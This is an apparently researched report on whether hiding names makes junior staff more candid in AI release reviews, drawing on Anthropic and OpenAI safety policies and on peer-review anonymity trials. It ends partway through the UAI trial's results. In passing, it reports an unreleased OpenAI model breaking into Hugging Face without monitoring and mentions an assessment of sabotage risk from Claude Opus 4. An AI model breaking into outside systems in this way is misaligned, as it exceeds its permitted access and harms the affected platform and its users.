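# Does anonymity make junior staff more candid on AI safety review panels? What trials of anonymous peer review can and cannot show

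## How a conference reviews a paper and how an AI developer reviews a release

A release review is an AI developer's internal process for judging whether a model is safe enough to deploy, either inside the company or to the public. Some of the staff who know a model's weak spots are junior, and the colleagues who hear their doubts may also decide their pay and promotion. If junior staff keep quiet, the company releases a model with a mistaken view of what its staff believe. Hiding names seems an obvious remedy. The closest randomised evidence on it comes from academic publishing, where the organisers of a 2022 machine learning conference hid reviewers' names from one another during discussion. How far that evidence applies to a company depends a good deal on how conference reviews and release reviews work, and the two differ more than their shared name suggests.

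### A paper at a conference

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at annual conferences. The organisers of each conference have a few months to choose among the submissions, and they typically send each paper to a panel of three or four volunteer reviewers who know the subject. The reviewers range from doctoral students to full professors, and all fill in the same form.

Each reviewer first reads the paper alone and writes a review describing its claims, merits and faults, with questions for the authors and an overall score on a fixed scale. Reviewers often also rate their confidence in the review. They usually cannot read the other reviews until they have submitted their own. At many conferences, the authors can then reply.

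The reviewers can then read one another's reviews and scores, and they discuss the paper in an online thread for about a week, without meeting. Any of them may change a score, and some post nothing. A meta-reviewer, usually a more senior researcher, reads the reviews, the authors' reply and the thread, urges reviewers who disagree to discuss their differences, and then decides whether to accept the paper or recommends a decision. The meta-reviewer doesn't have to follow the average score, so one well-argued objection can lead to the rejection of a paper that every other reviewer liked.

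Suppose three reviewers score a paper 7, 7 and 4 out of ten, and the 4 comes from a doctoral student who has found a gap in a proof. A professor on the panel replies that the gap is easy to fill. The student can then post a counterexample, which gives the meta-reviewer a decisive objection, or let the matter drop, which leaves a lone low score that nobody defended. Anonymity might affect this choice. The student's original objection is on record either way, because the written review came before anyone senior had spoken.

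The authors do not learn who reviewed them, but the meta-reviewer usually knows who wrote what. Conferences differ on whether reviewers can see each other's names. Under peer anonymity, which the 2022 organisers tested, panel members cannot see one another's names, though the decision-maker may. The decision-maker is whoever settles the outcome after hearing the panel, which here is the meta-reviewer.

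### What a randomised trial and a p-value are

A conference suits experiments because its organisers run the same procedure on hundreds of papers in the same few weeks. In a randomised trial, the experimenters randomly assign cases to groups, treat the groups differently, and compare the results. For example, they might let reviewers see each other's names during the discussion for about half the papers, chosen at random, and hide the names for the rest.

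The coin flip spreads quarrelsome papers, famous reviewers and lazy ones about equally across both groups, along with everything that nobody thought to measure. If meta-reviewers could choose when to hide names, they might do it for the papers where they expected a quarrel, and any difference between the groups might then come from the quarrels rather than the anonymity.

The two groups are only roughly alike, so their results will differ a little even if hiding names has no effect. Researchers use the p-value to judge whether a difference is larger than that. It is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if hiding names had no effect.

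One way to compute a p-value is to shuffle labels. Suppose reviewers write 4 posts per paper with names hidden and 3 with names visible, a gap of one post. If hiding names had no effect, the labels "hidden" and "visible" would have no bearing on the number of posts, so a researcher can reassign them to the papers at random and recalculate the gap, repeating this 10,000 times. If 300 of the shuffles produce a gap of one post or more in either direction, the p-value is 300 divided by 10,000, or 0.03. By convention, many researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05.

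People often misread a p-value of 0.03 as a 97 percent chance that hiding names works. A p-value also doesn't show whether an effect is large enough to matter. A high p-value from a small trial is weak evidence that there is no effect, because a small trial can easily miss a real one. And a p-value applies only to what the experimenters counted, such as the number of posts.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

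Much of the thinking about release reviews borrows from the safety case, a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, now writes a slightly different document, called a risk report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run of the format, explains that the name "safety case" might imply that the company had met a level of risk fixed in advance. The team wanted only to set out the level of risk as they saw it, and they judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 to be "very low, but not completely negligible".

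Risk Reports have since become a regular requirement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which sets out the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risk, took effect on July 8, 2026. It requires each report to cover every model Anthropic has released to the public, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in an earlier report. Each report describes how a model could do catastrophic harm, the evidence on what it can do and tends to do, and the safeguards. It must then explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

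Anthropic's subject-matter experts first assess the risks and draft the report. Anthropic then asks for internal feedback, especially on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders for feedback too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the feedback. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the Board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in who sits on the Board.

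The one exception is that the Board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if Anthropic rests much of its case on marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already create.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) called for "separate internal reviewers" to provide feedback on the report. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026), the company undertakes to "solicit" feedback and adds that it may use this feedback to improve the report. Anthropic called the changes in that version mostly clarifications, and the addition does look like one, because Bowman and colleagues had already revised their pilot over several rounds with their internal reviewers. Junior staff with a good objection should welcome the addition, since their objection can now change the text that the chief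 executive reads.

The loss of the word "separate" seems more important. In Version 3.0, Anthropic promised reviewers distinct from the drafters, which is at least recognisable as a panel. Since April, it could satisfy the wording by asking half the company for comments or by sending a note to two colleagues. The policy also leaves open whether commenters read each other's comments, and unless they do, making them anonymous to each other can have no effect.

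Risk Reports are also only loosely tied to releases. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months and states that it will not do so for each new model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. But the feedback step is part of the procedure for Risk Reports, and the policy does not extend it to these single-model analyses. The policy does require the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve relevant deployment decisions. An ordinary employee's most natural opportunity to comment may therefore come months before or after the release that worries them.

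Anthropic's policy sometimes requires a review from outside the company, for instance when a report on its most capable models has heavy redactions. Anthropic looks for outside reviewers with "reputational and other incentives making them likely to be candid", and it rules out teams whose revenue and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. No employee could pass that test, and the policy has no similar requirement for people who comment from inside the company, though it offers staff other protections, including an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy.

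### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) ties the review much more closely to deployment. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, along with some internal systems and major changes to existing ones. Before deployment, staff run automated tests on the model in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They write up the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model reaches the level OpenAI calls High, a Safeguards Report must follow, setting out how serious harm could occur, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work, and how much risk remains.

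Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group. On capabilities, the group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. On safeguards, it can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. The group is the closest thing to a standing panel at either company. OpenAI describes it as an "internal, cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders", and its announcement of the same rules, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes it as a team of "internal safety leaders".

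The group only advises. OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision. It also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses the chair, and may act without the group's participation. The chair settles any matter the members cannot. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. At a conference, the meta-reviewer may also overrule the reviewers, but does not usually control whether they keep their posts the next year.

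In August 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed the claim from the Financial Times, and OpenAI then told the outlet that it had not disbanded the team. Both sides agree that senior people are now in charge of separate subjects, such as biology and cyber. According to OpenAI, all of them report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

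The Preparedness Framework had never given the Preparedness team the decision on dangerous models. The Safety Advisory Group made the recommendation and the chief executive decided, and nothing in either account of the reorganisation indicates that this changed. The Next Web therefore overstated the change, at least on paper, when it concluded that the decision had moved from a named team to senior staff inside the product teams. But the position of the people who supply the evidence may well have changed. An analyst who finds something alarming about a model's hacking ability may now answer to the leader responsible for cyber, whereas previously a team with a view across all the risks would have handled the finding. It is unclear whether this makes it easier or harder to speak up. The Next Web itself made the case for the new arrangement, arguing that warnings can pile up unread in a central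 team and that analysts may do better sitting next to the engineers.

The rules may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI said on August 18 it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems the company was building. OpenAI kept using the old categories in the meantime. On September 1, it declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the public account of a later model's tests and safeguards, still followed the framework's categories and thresholds on November 17. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union, also relies on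 the advisory group's recommendations and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how decisions work.

Google DeepMind has a comparable policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. Its third version, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in September 2025, covers more risks and refines the process for assessing them. The company updated the announcement in April 2026. The comparison below uses Anthropic and OpenAI, whose published procedures describe each step from the first draft to the person who decides.

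### Where junior staff take part, and whether anyone knows their names

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published rules provide for junior staff on safety review panels, although the question in this report's title assumes that some serve on them. OpenAI's panel consists of leaders, more or less by definition. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decide, and the policy reserves no place in the feedback step for people of a given rank.

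Junior staff can still take part earlier, by running the tests and drafting the results. Anthropic refers to "subject matter experts" and OpenAI does not specify who compiles its reports, but it would be surprising if everyone involved were senior. Junior staff probably have the most influence as drafters, since a drafter decides which odd results go into the main text and which into an appendix. Drafting is also the role least like conference reviewing, because a drafter works inside a team, under a manager, on a document that others will sign.

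Junior staff can also comment, particularly at Anthropic. The company asks for feedback on the draft report, and it shares the final, unredacted version with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one with all staff who hold regular clearance. Until July 2026 it had promised the unredacted version to everyone with regular clearance, but it restricted access because some of the material had become too sensitive and the company was growing. Readers of the final report can object, for example if they think the public version leaves out too much, but by then the chief executive has approved it. Ordinary employees at OpenAI get less information. They can request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information, and anyone can raise concerns about violations of the framework.

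The remaining route is the staff survey, which Anthropic used when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6's capabilities. Respondents answer the questions they are given and don't have to persuade a panel.

Under Anthropic's policy, the commenters' feedback goes to the chief executive, the Board and the Trust, but the policy doesn't specify whether their names go with it. In the only published example, the 2025 pilot, Bowman and colleagues named their two internal reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, on the front page and released the full text of their review. They published it alongside a review from METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

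Both named reviewers accepted the report's overall estimate of risk but doubted some of its evidence and argument, and the drafters wrote that they did not endorse every concern. So reviewers can be critical even when they are publicly named, at least on the internal Alignment Stress-Testing team, which did this review and whose work includes looking for faults. This is weak evidence that a first-year engineer would be as critical of a draft written by their manager. No one can tell what the two reviewers would have written anonymously.

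This limits where a company could copy the conference experiment. At Anthropic, the natural place to try it is the feedback step. At OpenAI, hiding names inside the Safety Advisory Group would hide leaders from other leaders, which might be worth doing but would not help junior staff.

### The two settings side by side

A company has far fewer cases to review than a conference, which limits what it could learn from a trial of its own. Anthropic produces a Risk Report every three to six months, or two to four a year. Suppose it produces four in a year and hides commenters' names on two of them. There are only six ways to choose those two reports. Even with the most lopsided result possible, the p-value cannot fall below about 0.33, because that split and its mirror image make up two of the six. With eight reports, four of them with names hidden, there are 70 possible splits and the minimum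 p-value falls to about 0.03, but eight reports take two to four years.

OpenAI reviews releases more often. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the card for GPT-6.2 came out less than eleven weeks apart. But it still reviews far fewer releases than a conference reviews papers. A company could get around this by randomising people instead of reports, so that half the commenters sign and half do not. However, the commenters would all discuss the same model and would very likely talk to each other.

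The settings also differ in whether anyone finds out who was right. A conference almost never does, since later citations measure attention more than correctness and many rejected papers are published elsewhere. A developer sometimes does. Constantin reported that OpenAI had no monitoring on the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the company had underestimated the model's abilities, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. That judgment was about testing, before any release, but it shows how an incident can expose a bad decision.

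A year without a catastrophe is much weaker evidence. If staff put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent and the true chance is 1 percent, 99 years in 100 will still pass without one, and the estimate will look accurate. A company that holds back a model because it feared a danger that didn't exist may never discover its mistake.

| | Conference review of a paper | Release review at an AI developer |
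|---|---|---|
| Panel size | Usually three or four reviewers | No published number. Anthropic's 2025 pilot had two named internal reviewers; OpenAI has an advisory group of leaders |
| Who decides | The meta-reviewer decides or recommends | Anthropic: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI: the chief executive or a designated person |
| Who sees names | The meta-reviewer, usually; fellow reviewers at some conferences; the authors do not | The published rules do not settle it. Anthropic named its pilot reviewers to the public |
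| Cases a year | Hundreds, and more than ten thousand at the largest conferences | Anthropic: two to four Risk Reports, plus analyses of single models. OpenAI: one review for each deployment its framework covers |
| What a participant can lose | The good opinion of a researcher who may later judge their work or job application | A manager's goodwill, a promotion, possibly the job |
| Is the right answer ever learned? | Rarely | Sometimes, when an incident shows that a model was less safe than people thought; hardly ever when the mistake was too much caution |

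## What candour is and how it can be measured

Candour here means telling the panel what one privately judges to be true and relevant, including what is unwelcome. A trial of anonymity could check whether people did this, but it can rarely check whether hiding names led to better decisions, because conferences and companies seldom learn who was right.

### The candour gap

Suppose an engineer privately thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model's safeguards will fail within a year, but tells the panel 2 percent. Her candour gap is her private estimate minus her stated one, or 8 percentage points. By this definition, anonymity makes staff more candid if it shrinks the average gap.

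If one reviewer understates a risk by 8 percentage points and another exaggerates it by 8, their gaps average to zero and the panel looks perfectly candid. It is safer to average the size of the gaps and report their direction separately, since the usual worry about junior staff is that they play risks down. For rare catastrophes, a ratio would be better than subtraction, because someone who privately believes the risk is 1 percent and states 0.1 percent has a gap of only 0.9 points but has understated the danger tenfold.

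Much of what a panel needs to hear isn't numerical. If the engineer knows that a key test ran on an outdated version of the model and doesn't mention it, she is holding back, even though there are no numbers to subtract. In such cases, we can measure candour by asking whether she knew and whether she told the panel.

A small gap doesn't make a panel accurate. The engineer's 10 percent estimate may be far too high, although her colleagues can correct it only if they hear it. A company could also close the gap by hiring only people who already think its models are safe.

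### Five things often measured instead

Private judgments are hard to observe, so researchers usually measure something easier. In the 2022 conference trial, for example, Rastogi, Song and colleagues counted posts and asked reviewers how comfortable they had felt expressing their opinions (*A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, 2024).

The number of comments is the easiest thing to count, but it can be a misleading measure of candour. A junior analyst who thinks a safety case has a hole in it might post six times in the discussion, each time to agree with somebody senior. His candour gap would be as wide as if he had stayed silent, yet he would score six and a colleague who wrote once, to point out the hole, would score one.

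A rating of tone would not pick out a polite sentence that can stop a release, such as "I may have missed something, but I think these results come from last month's model." Researchers are interested in rudeness because they often take it as a sign that people have lost their inhibitions.

Reported comfort can even be lower among people who were more candid. An analyst who tells a director that the report is wrong may feel more uncomfortable than a colleague who decided beforehand to keep his doubts to himself. Comfort ratings do measure how hard it feels to speak up, but they don't show who spoke up despite finding it hard.

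Influence on the outcome depends on the listeners as much as the speaker. If the engineer tells the panel 10 percent and the chief executive deploys the model anyway, she had no influence, but her gap is zero. If she had lowered her estimate to 5 percent to seem reasonable, she might have been more persuasive but less candid.

More disagreement is evidence of more candour only if people privately disagreed to begin with. Disagreement is the most tempting substitute for measuring candour directly, because the fear is that people suppress it. But a reviewer who privately agrees with everyone and says so has no gap between his private and stated views. Another reviewer might privately put a risk at 1 percent but tell the panel 20 percent and call the release reckless, perhaps because he wants a reputation for rigour. His gap is minus 19 points, even though he has added to the disagreement.

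### Experiments that counted critical remarks

The experiments that came closest to measuring candour used group decision support systems, which are networked computers on which group members type ideas and comments for one another to read, often while sitting in the same room. Researchers could attach names to the comments or leave them off and keep everything else the same, which is a much cleaner comparison than one between a chat program and a meeting. In some experiments they counted critical remarks.

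*The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task* (Jessup, Connolly and Galegher, 1990) reports one such experiment, in which 80 business students in 20 groups tried to find solutions to a campus parking problem. Anonymous members wrote more comments, were "more critical and probing", and more often built on other people's ideas.

Postmes and Lea (2000), in *Social processes and group decision making*, later converted the results of this and eleven other studies to a common scale, the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive r means that anonymous groups produced more of what was measured than named groups did. By a common rule of thumb, an r of 0.1 is a small effect, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. For the parking experiment, r was 0.66 for all comments, 0.48 for critical remarks and −0.05, or practically nothing, for original solutions.

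Some later accounts have confused these outcomes. *Influence of Anonymity in a Group Problem-Solving Environment* (Sylvester, 2000), a master's thesis for the US Air Force, listed the parking experiment as evidence that anonymous groups reach better decisions, on the grounds that they generated more solutions. Postmes and Lea's figure gives no sign that they did, and a larger number of solutions would not show that the solutions were better.

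*Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone on Idea Generation in Computer-Mediated Groups* (Connolly, Jessup and Valacich, 1990) reports an experiment with 72 business students in 23 groups. Each group included a confederate who was instructed to type either supportive or critical comments. Anonymous groups with a critical confederate produced the most comments and the most original solutions, but the average quality of a solution was the same in every condition. Named groups with a supportive confederate produced the fewest comments and solutions, yet they were the most satisfied and thought themselves the most effective, which is a good reason to distrust comfort ratings. The critical confederate also shows that a person can write criticism without having to believe it.

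Postmes and Lea pooled six studies covering 160 groups and found that anonymity had a large effect on critical remarks (0.51), although the studies differed a good deal. The effect on decision quality, from eight studies covering 220 groups, was −0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.12, so any improvement in decisions in these settings was very small.

Five of the six studies appear below, with Postmes and Lea's effect sizes. They include Valacich, Dennis and Nunamaker's 1992 experiment on group size, Jessup and Tansik's *Decision Making in an Automated Environment* (1991), and McLeod, Baron and colleagues' *The Eyes Have It* (1997). The sixth, by Sosik, found a weaker rise in critical remarks, with an effect size of 0.23.

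| Study | Participants | Effect on critical remarks (r) | Effect on decision quality (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connolly and colleagues | 72 business students, 23 groups | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Jessup, Connolly and Galegher | 80 business students, 20 groups | 0.48 | None in the meta-analysis |
| Jessup and Tansik | 80 business students, 20 groups | −0.11 | None in the meta-analysis |
| Valacich and colleagues | 126 business students, 22 groups | 0.69 | −0.13 |
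| McLeod and colleagues | 156 undergraduate and graduate students, 39 groups | 0.79 | 0.01 |

The large effect in the last row is for critical remarks against members who held a minority opinion. McLeod and colleagues also found that hiding names led to more arguments for the minority view, with an r of 0.50. Anonymity seems to have emboldened both the dissenters and the people attacking them, so a junior reviewer with an unpopular doubt might not feel much better off.

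Postmes and Lea point out that none of the six studies examined what people were criticising. They suspect that some participants were complaining about the software. In the three studies with ratings of the system's effectiveness, participants rated the anonymous version lower, and the ratings had a correlation of −0.97 with the number of critical remarks. With only three data points, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in six. The suspicion is reasonable, but the correlation gives it little support.

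Anonymity also had a larger average effect on critical remarks where named members could see who was who, because they sat close together or had met beforehand (0.68), than where a name was little more than a tag on a message (0.19, not reliably different from zero). These averages fit the idea that anonymity matters most where people can put a face to a name, which would be encouraging for a company whose staff all know each other, but Jessup and Tansik's experiment is harder to reconcile with it. Groups of four worked either together or apart, and among those who worked apart, the anonymous members were *less* critical than the named ones (r = −0.65). If a name tag revealed so little, removing it should have made little difference in either direction. In the same experiment, anonymity raised the total number of comments (r = 0.26) without raising the number of critical ones, which shows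 how far two of the substitutes can diverge.

All the participants who supplied these counts of critical remarks were students. Only one of the twelve studies in the meta-analysis used working managers, 60 of them in 12 groups, and it contributed only a count of all comments. Most groups were strangers or near-strangers who met for about half an hour, and nobody could lose a promotion. It is unclear which way this biases the results. Students with nothing to fear had little reason to hold back under their own names, so the experiments may understate what anonymity would do for a nervous employee. But the students also had little reason to care about the answer, and it is easy to criticise when nothing depends on it.

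Anonymity can also make people conform more to their group. The usual argument for hiding names is that people escape punishment for breaking with their colleagues. Postmes and Lea describe a second effect, in which people who cannot tell each other apart think of themselves less as individuals and more as group members, and so follow the group's norms more closely. *Social Influence in Computer-Mediated Communication* (Postmes, Spears and colleagues, 2001) reports an experiment in which some groups were subtly primed to value efficiency and others to value helping people. The anonymous groups' solutions followed the primed norm more closely than those of the named groups.

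Postmes and Lea give a less formal example, quoting two researchers on experiments that went wrong. In one anonymous group, a member began posting silly comments and another joined in. The third member pleaded with them to return to the task, then gave up and joined in too.

If the norm on a panel is to be upbeat about the product, hiding names might widen the candour gap, which is the difference between what people privately think and what they state. But people may also come to believe in the norms they follow, in which case the panel becomes more uniform and the gap stays at zero. A count of critical remarks cannot distinguish these cases, because it covers only what people state. Measuring the gap also requires some record of what they privately think.

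### Asking the same person twice

The most direct method is to ask each person for a private estimate just before the panel meets, record the estimate they give the panel, and ask them privately again afterwards. Suppose the engineer privately answers 10 percent, then tells the panel 2 percent. If she privately answers 9 percent afterwards, she held back. If she answers 2 percent, the panel may have persuaded her, which is a legitimate result of discussion. The first two estimates are the same in both cases, so the final one is needed to tell them apart.

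Conference reviewing offers a partial version of this, because the organisers have each reviewer's score from before and after the discussion. But the other reviewers see the early score, so it isn't private, and a change in it is hard to interpret. Rastogi and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Teplitskiy and colleagues showed reviewers scores from invented reviewers. The real reviewers changed their own scores 47 percent of the time. They lowered initially high scores 64 percent of the time and raised initially low ones only 24 percent of the time, which is not what one would expect if seeing other people's opinions mainly made critics back down. Some who changed their scores may have noticed a fault they had missed, and others may have given way while privately thinking they had been right. A confidential final score would have helped to distinguish the two groups.

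This method fails if people don't believe that the private answer is private. An employee who suspects that managers can trace the survey will alter both answers, and the data won't show the gap between what she thinks and what she tells the panel. Asking the question before the panel meets may also change her behaviour. If she has just written down 10 percent, she may find it harder to tell the panel 2 percent, which would make the panel more candid than it would normally be. Asking afterwards may record a view that the discussion has changed, since people sometimes come to believe what they have heard themselves argue.

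The measure also needs a rule for silence, because if the engineer tells the panel nothing, there is no y to subtract. It is probably sensible to treat her as having accepted the draft's estimate, since her colleagues will assume that she did. The measure also leaves out any doubt on a subject that the researcher didn't think to ask about.

### Planting known flaws

The other method is to put a known error into a document and see who reports it. The organisers might calculate a failure rate in a table from the wrong total, or attribute a test to a model version it was never run on. They then record which reviewers report the error to the panel, and correct the document before anyone relies on it. This measures what people do rather than what they believe about themselves. The organisers also know the right answer, which is rare in safety reviews.

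The main weakness of counting how many reviewers report a planted flaw is that those who stay quiet may not have noticed it, so the count mixes candour with the ability to spot the flaw. Suppose 20 reviewers work under their own names and 20 work anonymously, and 6 of the named reviewers report the flaw, against 8 of the anonymous ones. By that count, anonymity seems to help a little. But suppose confidential interviews, held before anyone reveals that the flaw was planted, show that 12 of the named reviewers had spotted it and only 10 of the anonymous ones had. Among reviewers who noticed the flaw, half of the named ones and four fifths of the anonymous ones then reported it, which is a large gain in candour. Fewer anonymous reviewers noticed the flaw in the first place, perhaps because they read less carefully when nobody could give them credit.

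The interviews have some of the same problems as private questions. A reviewer who noticed the flaw and kept quiet may be embarrassed to admit it, and one who missed it may claim to have seen it. Asking reviewers to describe the flaw without hints helps catch false claims, but it doesn't identify those who saw the flaw and won't admit it.

Planted flaws also have to be errors that the organisers can verify, and these are the easiest for a junior person to raise. Pointing out a wrong total to a director is awkward at worst. Telling the same director that the whole argument for release is too weak is much harder, and organisers can't test for this with a planted flaw because nobody knows in advance whether the criticism is correct. A panel could therefore report every planted error and still keep quiet about the judgments that matter most. Staff who learn that some errors are planted may also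 start to treat real ones as part of a test.

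## What the 2022 conference trial did and found

The organisers of the 2022 trial compared papers whose reviewers' names were hidden with papers whose reviewers' names were visible. They looked at how much reviewers posted, which reviewers' scores the decisions matched, how polite the posts were, and how reviewers described the experience. All four are indirect measures of candour, because the organisers planted no flaws and did not ask reviewers for their private judgments. But the reviewers were experts and their discussions helped decide which papers the conference published, so the results are more relevant to a company than those of most of the student experiments.

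### How the organisers split the conference

The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), a selective annual conference, received 701 submissions in 2022. Rastogi and colleagues, one of whom helped to run the conference, randomly assigned 351 papers to an anonymous group, where the reviewers of a paper could not see one another's names, and 350 to a named group, where they could. They also randomly assigned each reviewer to review papers in only one group, so that no one could carry habits from an anonymous discussion into a named one.

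Authors later withdrew 69 papers, mostly after the reviews came out. Of these, 29 were from the anonymous group and 40 from the named group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That left 322 papers in the anonymous group and 310 in the named group, with an average of 3.6 reviewers each. A typical reviewer handled about four papers.

Of the 581 reviewers who had signed up, 65 also dropped out, some by failing to submit their reviews on time. Meta-reviewers and the conference's program chairs found emergency replacements, 26 for the anonymous group and 36 for the named group, which brought each group to 289. They chose these replacements themselves, so the randomisation doesn't cover them. The named group ended up with 181 senior reviewers and the anonymous group with 169. A meta-reviewer in a hurry may well turn to an established colleague, which could explain some of that imbalance,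 but the published figures don't give the replacements' ranks.

Rastogi and colleagues counted graduate students and postdoctoral researchers as junior and everyone else, including professors, research scientists and research engineers, as senior. They took each person's position from a profile on OpenReview, the website that hosted the discussions, or searched the web for it. They acknowledge that this division is crude. It treats a postdoc with ten years of publications as junior and an engineer in a first job as senior. By this definition, almost every technical employee of an AI developer would be senior.

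The meta-reviewers, who all came from one pool, saw every reviewer's name in both groups. The organisers asked them not to reveal names in the discussion. The trial therefore tested only anonymity among reviewers. A doctoral student in the anonymous group was still writing for a meta-reviewer who knew her name, and she had reasons to care what that person thought. According to UAI's *Reviewing Instructions* (2022), meta-reviewers graded the quality of every review, and the top reviewers won free registration and a place on a public list.

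The organisers told reviewers that a trial would compare ways of anonymising the process, and let them opt out, but withheld the details. People may behave differently when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Rastogi and colleagues worry that this may have made reviewers reluctant to change their minds, in case it looked like deference to a famous name. If so, the named group behaved more like the anonymous one than it normally would, and the trial understates the effect of hiding names.

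It is also unclear which days of discussion the study covers. The organisers emailed reviewers about the experiment on April 29, 2022. On UAI's timetable, reviewers had by then spent ten days in a discussion that included the authors, and April 29 was the first day of a six-day discussion without them. Rastogi and colleagues describe the discussion they studied as one that included authors, so their count of posts may cover those first ten days, when many posts would have been replies to authors. If it does, some of the posts had little to do with whether co-reviewers could see each other's names, and any effect would look smaller than it was.

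### Senior reviewers wrote most of the extra posts

Rastogi and colleagues counted the posts for each pairing of a reviewer with a paper, excluding the initial review. Reviewers in the anonymous group wrote 611 posts across 1,163 pairings (0.53 per pairing), and those in the named group wrote 514 across 1,118 (0.46 per pairing). The p-value was 0.051, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05, but 0.049 would be about equally strong evidence. The 2024 preprint describes the increase as roughly 10 percent, but it is 14 percent when calculated from these counts.

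Reviewers in both groups posted little. Papers received an average of 1.9 posts from their reviewers when names were hidden and 1.7 when they were visible, a difference of about one post for every four papers. In nearly two thirds of reviewer-paper pairings, the reviewer posted nothing.

The worry about junior staff is that they stay silent, and on the whole anonymity did not bring silent reviewers into the discussion. Reviewers posted at least once in 36 percent of anonymous pairings and 34 percent of named ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.43). Those who posted wrote an average of 1.46 posts when anonymous and 1.34 when named, so most of the increase in posts came from second and third posts. Rastogi and colleagues added the comparison of posting with not posting in the journal version, and it does not appear in the preprint.

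The split by rank is the most important result for assessing junior candour. The junior shares in the table come from subtracting the published senior figures from the totals.

| | Anonymous group | Named group |
|---|---|---|
| Junior reviewers: posts per pairing | 0.58 (273 of 468) | 0.57 (232 of 410) |
| Junior reviewers: posted at least once | 40% (189 of 468) | 42% (171 of 410) |
| Senior reviewers: posts per pairing | 0.49 (338 of 695) | 0.40 (282 of 708) |
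| Senior reviewers: posted at least once | 33% (230 of 695) | 30% (214 of 708) |

Junior reviewers posted at almost the same rate in both groups, and a slightly smaller share of them posted at all in the anonymous group, so this is not evidence that they speak more when their names are hidden. Senior reviewers posted 22 percent more.

The raw totals can mislead. Junior reviewers wrote 41 more posts in the anonymous group, but that group happened to have 58 more junior pairings. At the rate juniors posted under their own names, the anonymous group's 468 junior pairings would have produced about 265 posts. Juniors wrote 273, which leaves 8 extra posts that anonymity might explain. The same calculation for senior reviewers gives 61 extra posts. After adjusting for the mix of ranks, seniors wrote almost nine tenths of the extra posts.

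Juniors also posted more than seniors in both groups, including the one where names were visible. Rastogi and colleagues described the figures as surprising, given the concern that visible names suppress junior reviewers, and called for further inquiry. The figures don't disprove the concern, because they count posts without measuring whether juniors disagreed with anyone.

Senior reviewers may have posted more when their seniority was hidden because they could no longer rely on their names to give their scores weight, and had to argue for them instead. Or they may have more reputation to lose by being wrong in front of colleagues, and so post more freely when anonymous. The trial can't distinguish these explanations, and the difference between the ranks may not be real.

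Rastogi and colleagues did not publish a separate significance test for each rank, but their overall p-value implies that the number of posts per pairing had a standard deviation of about 0.8. On that basis, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change among juniors runs from about −0.09 to 0.12 posts, so hiding names could have made them post anywhere from 16 percent less to 22 percent more. The difference between the senior and junior increases has a p-value of around 0.3, so the trial does not establish that anonymity makes senior reviewers post more but has no effect on junior ones. It gives no sign of an effect on how much juniors post, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one in either direction.

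Even the overall p-value is probably too low. The preprint gives the sample size as 2,281, the number of pairings, which suggests that the test treated each pairing as independent. They aren't independent, because a talkative reviewer posts more on all four of their papers and one post tends to prompt another. If a fifth of the variation in posting came from differences between reviewers, then with four papers each, the margin of error would grow by about a quarter and the p-value would rise from 0.051 to about 0.12.

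### Whose score the decision matched

People arguing for anonymity most often cite the result on seniority influence, which is how much more senior reviewers' initial opinions affect the final decision than junior reviewers' opinions do. Rastogi and colleagues measured this with a score they called beta, which they calculated only for the 242 papers in each group that had at least one senior and one junior reviewer.

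Beta depends on which reviewer's initial score was closest to the final decision. The closest score is the highest one if the meta-reviewer accepted the paper and the lowest one if the meta-reviewer rejected it. Beta is 1 if only senior reviewers gave that score, −1 if only junior reviewers did, and 0 if both did.

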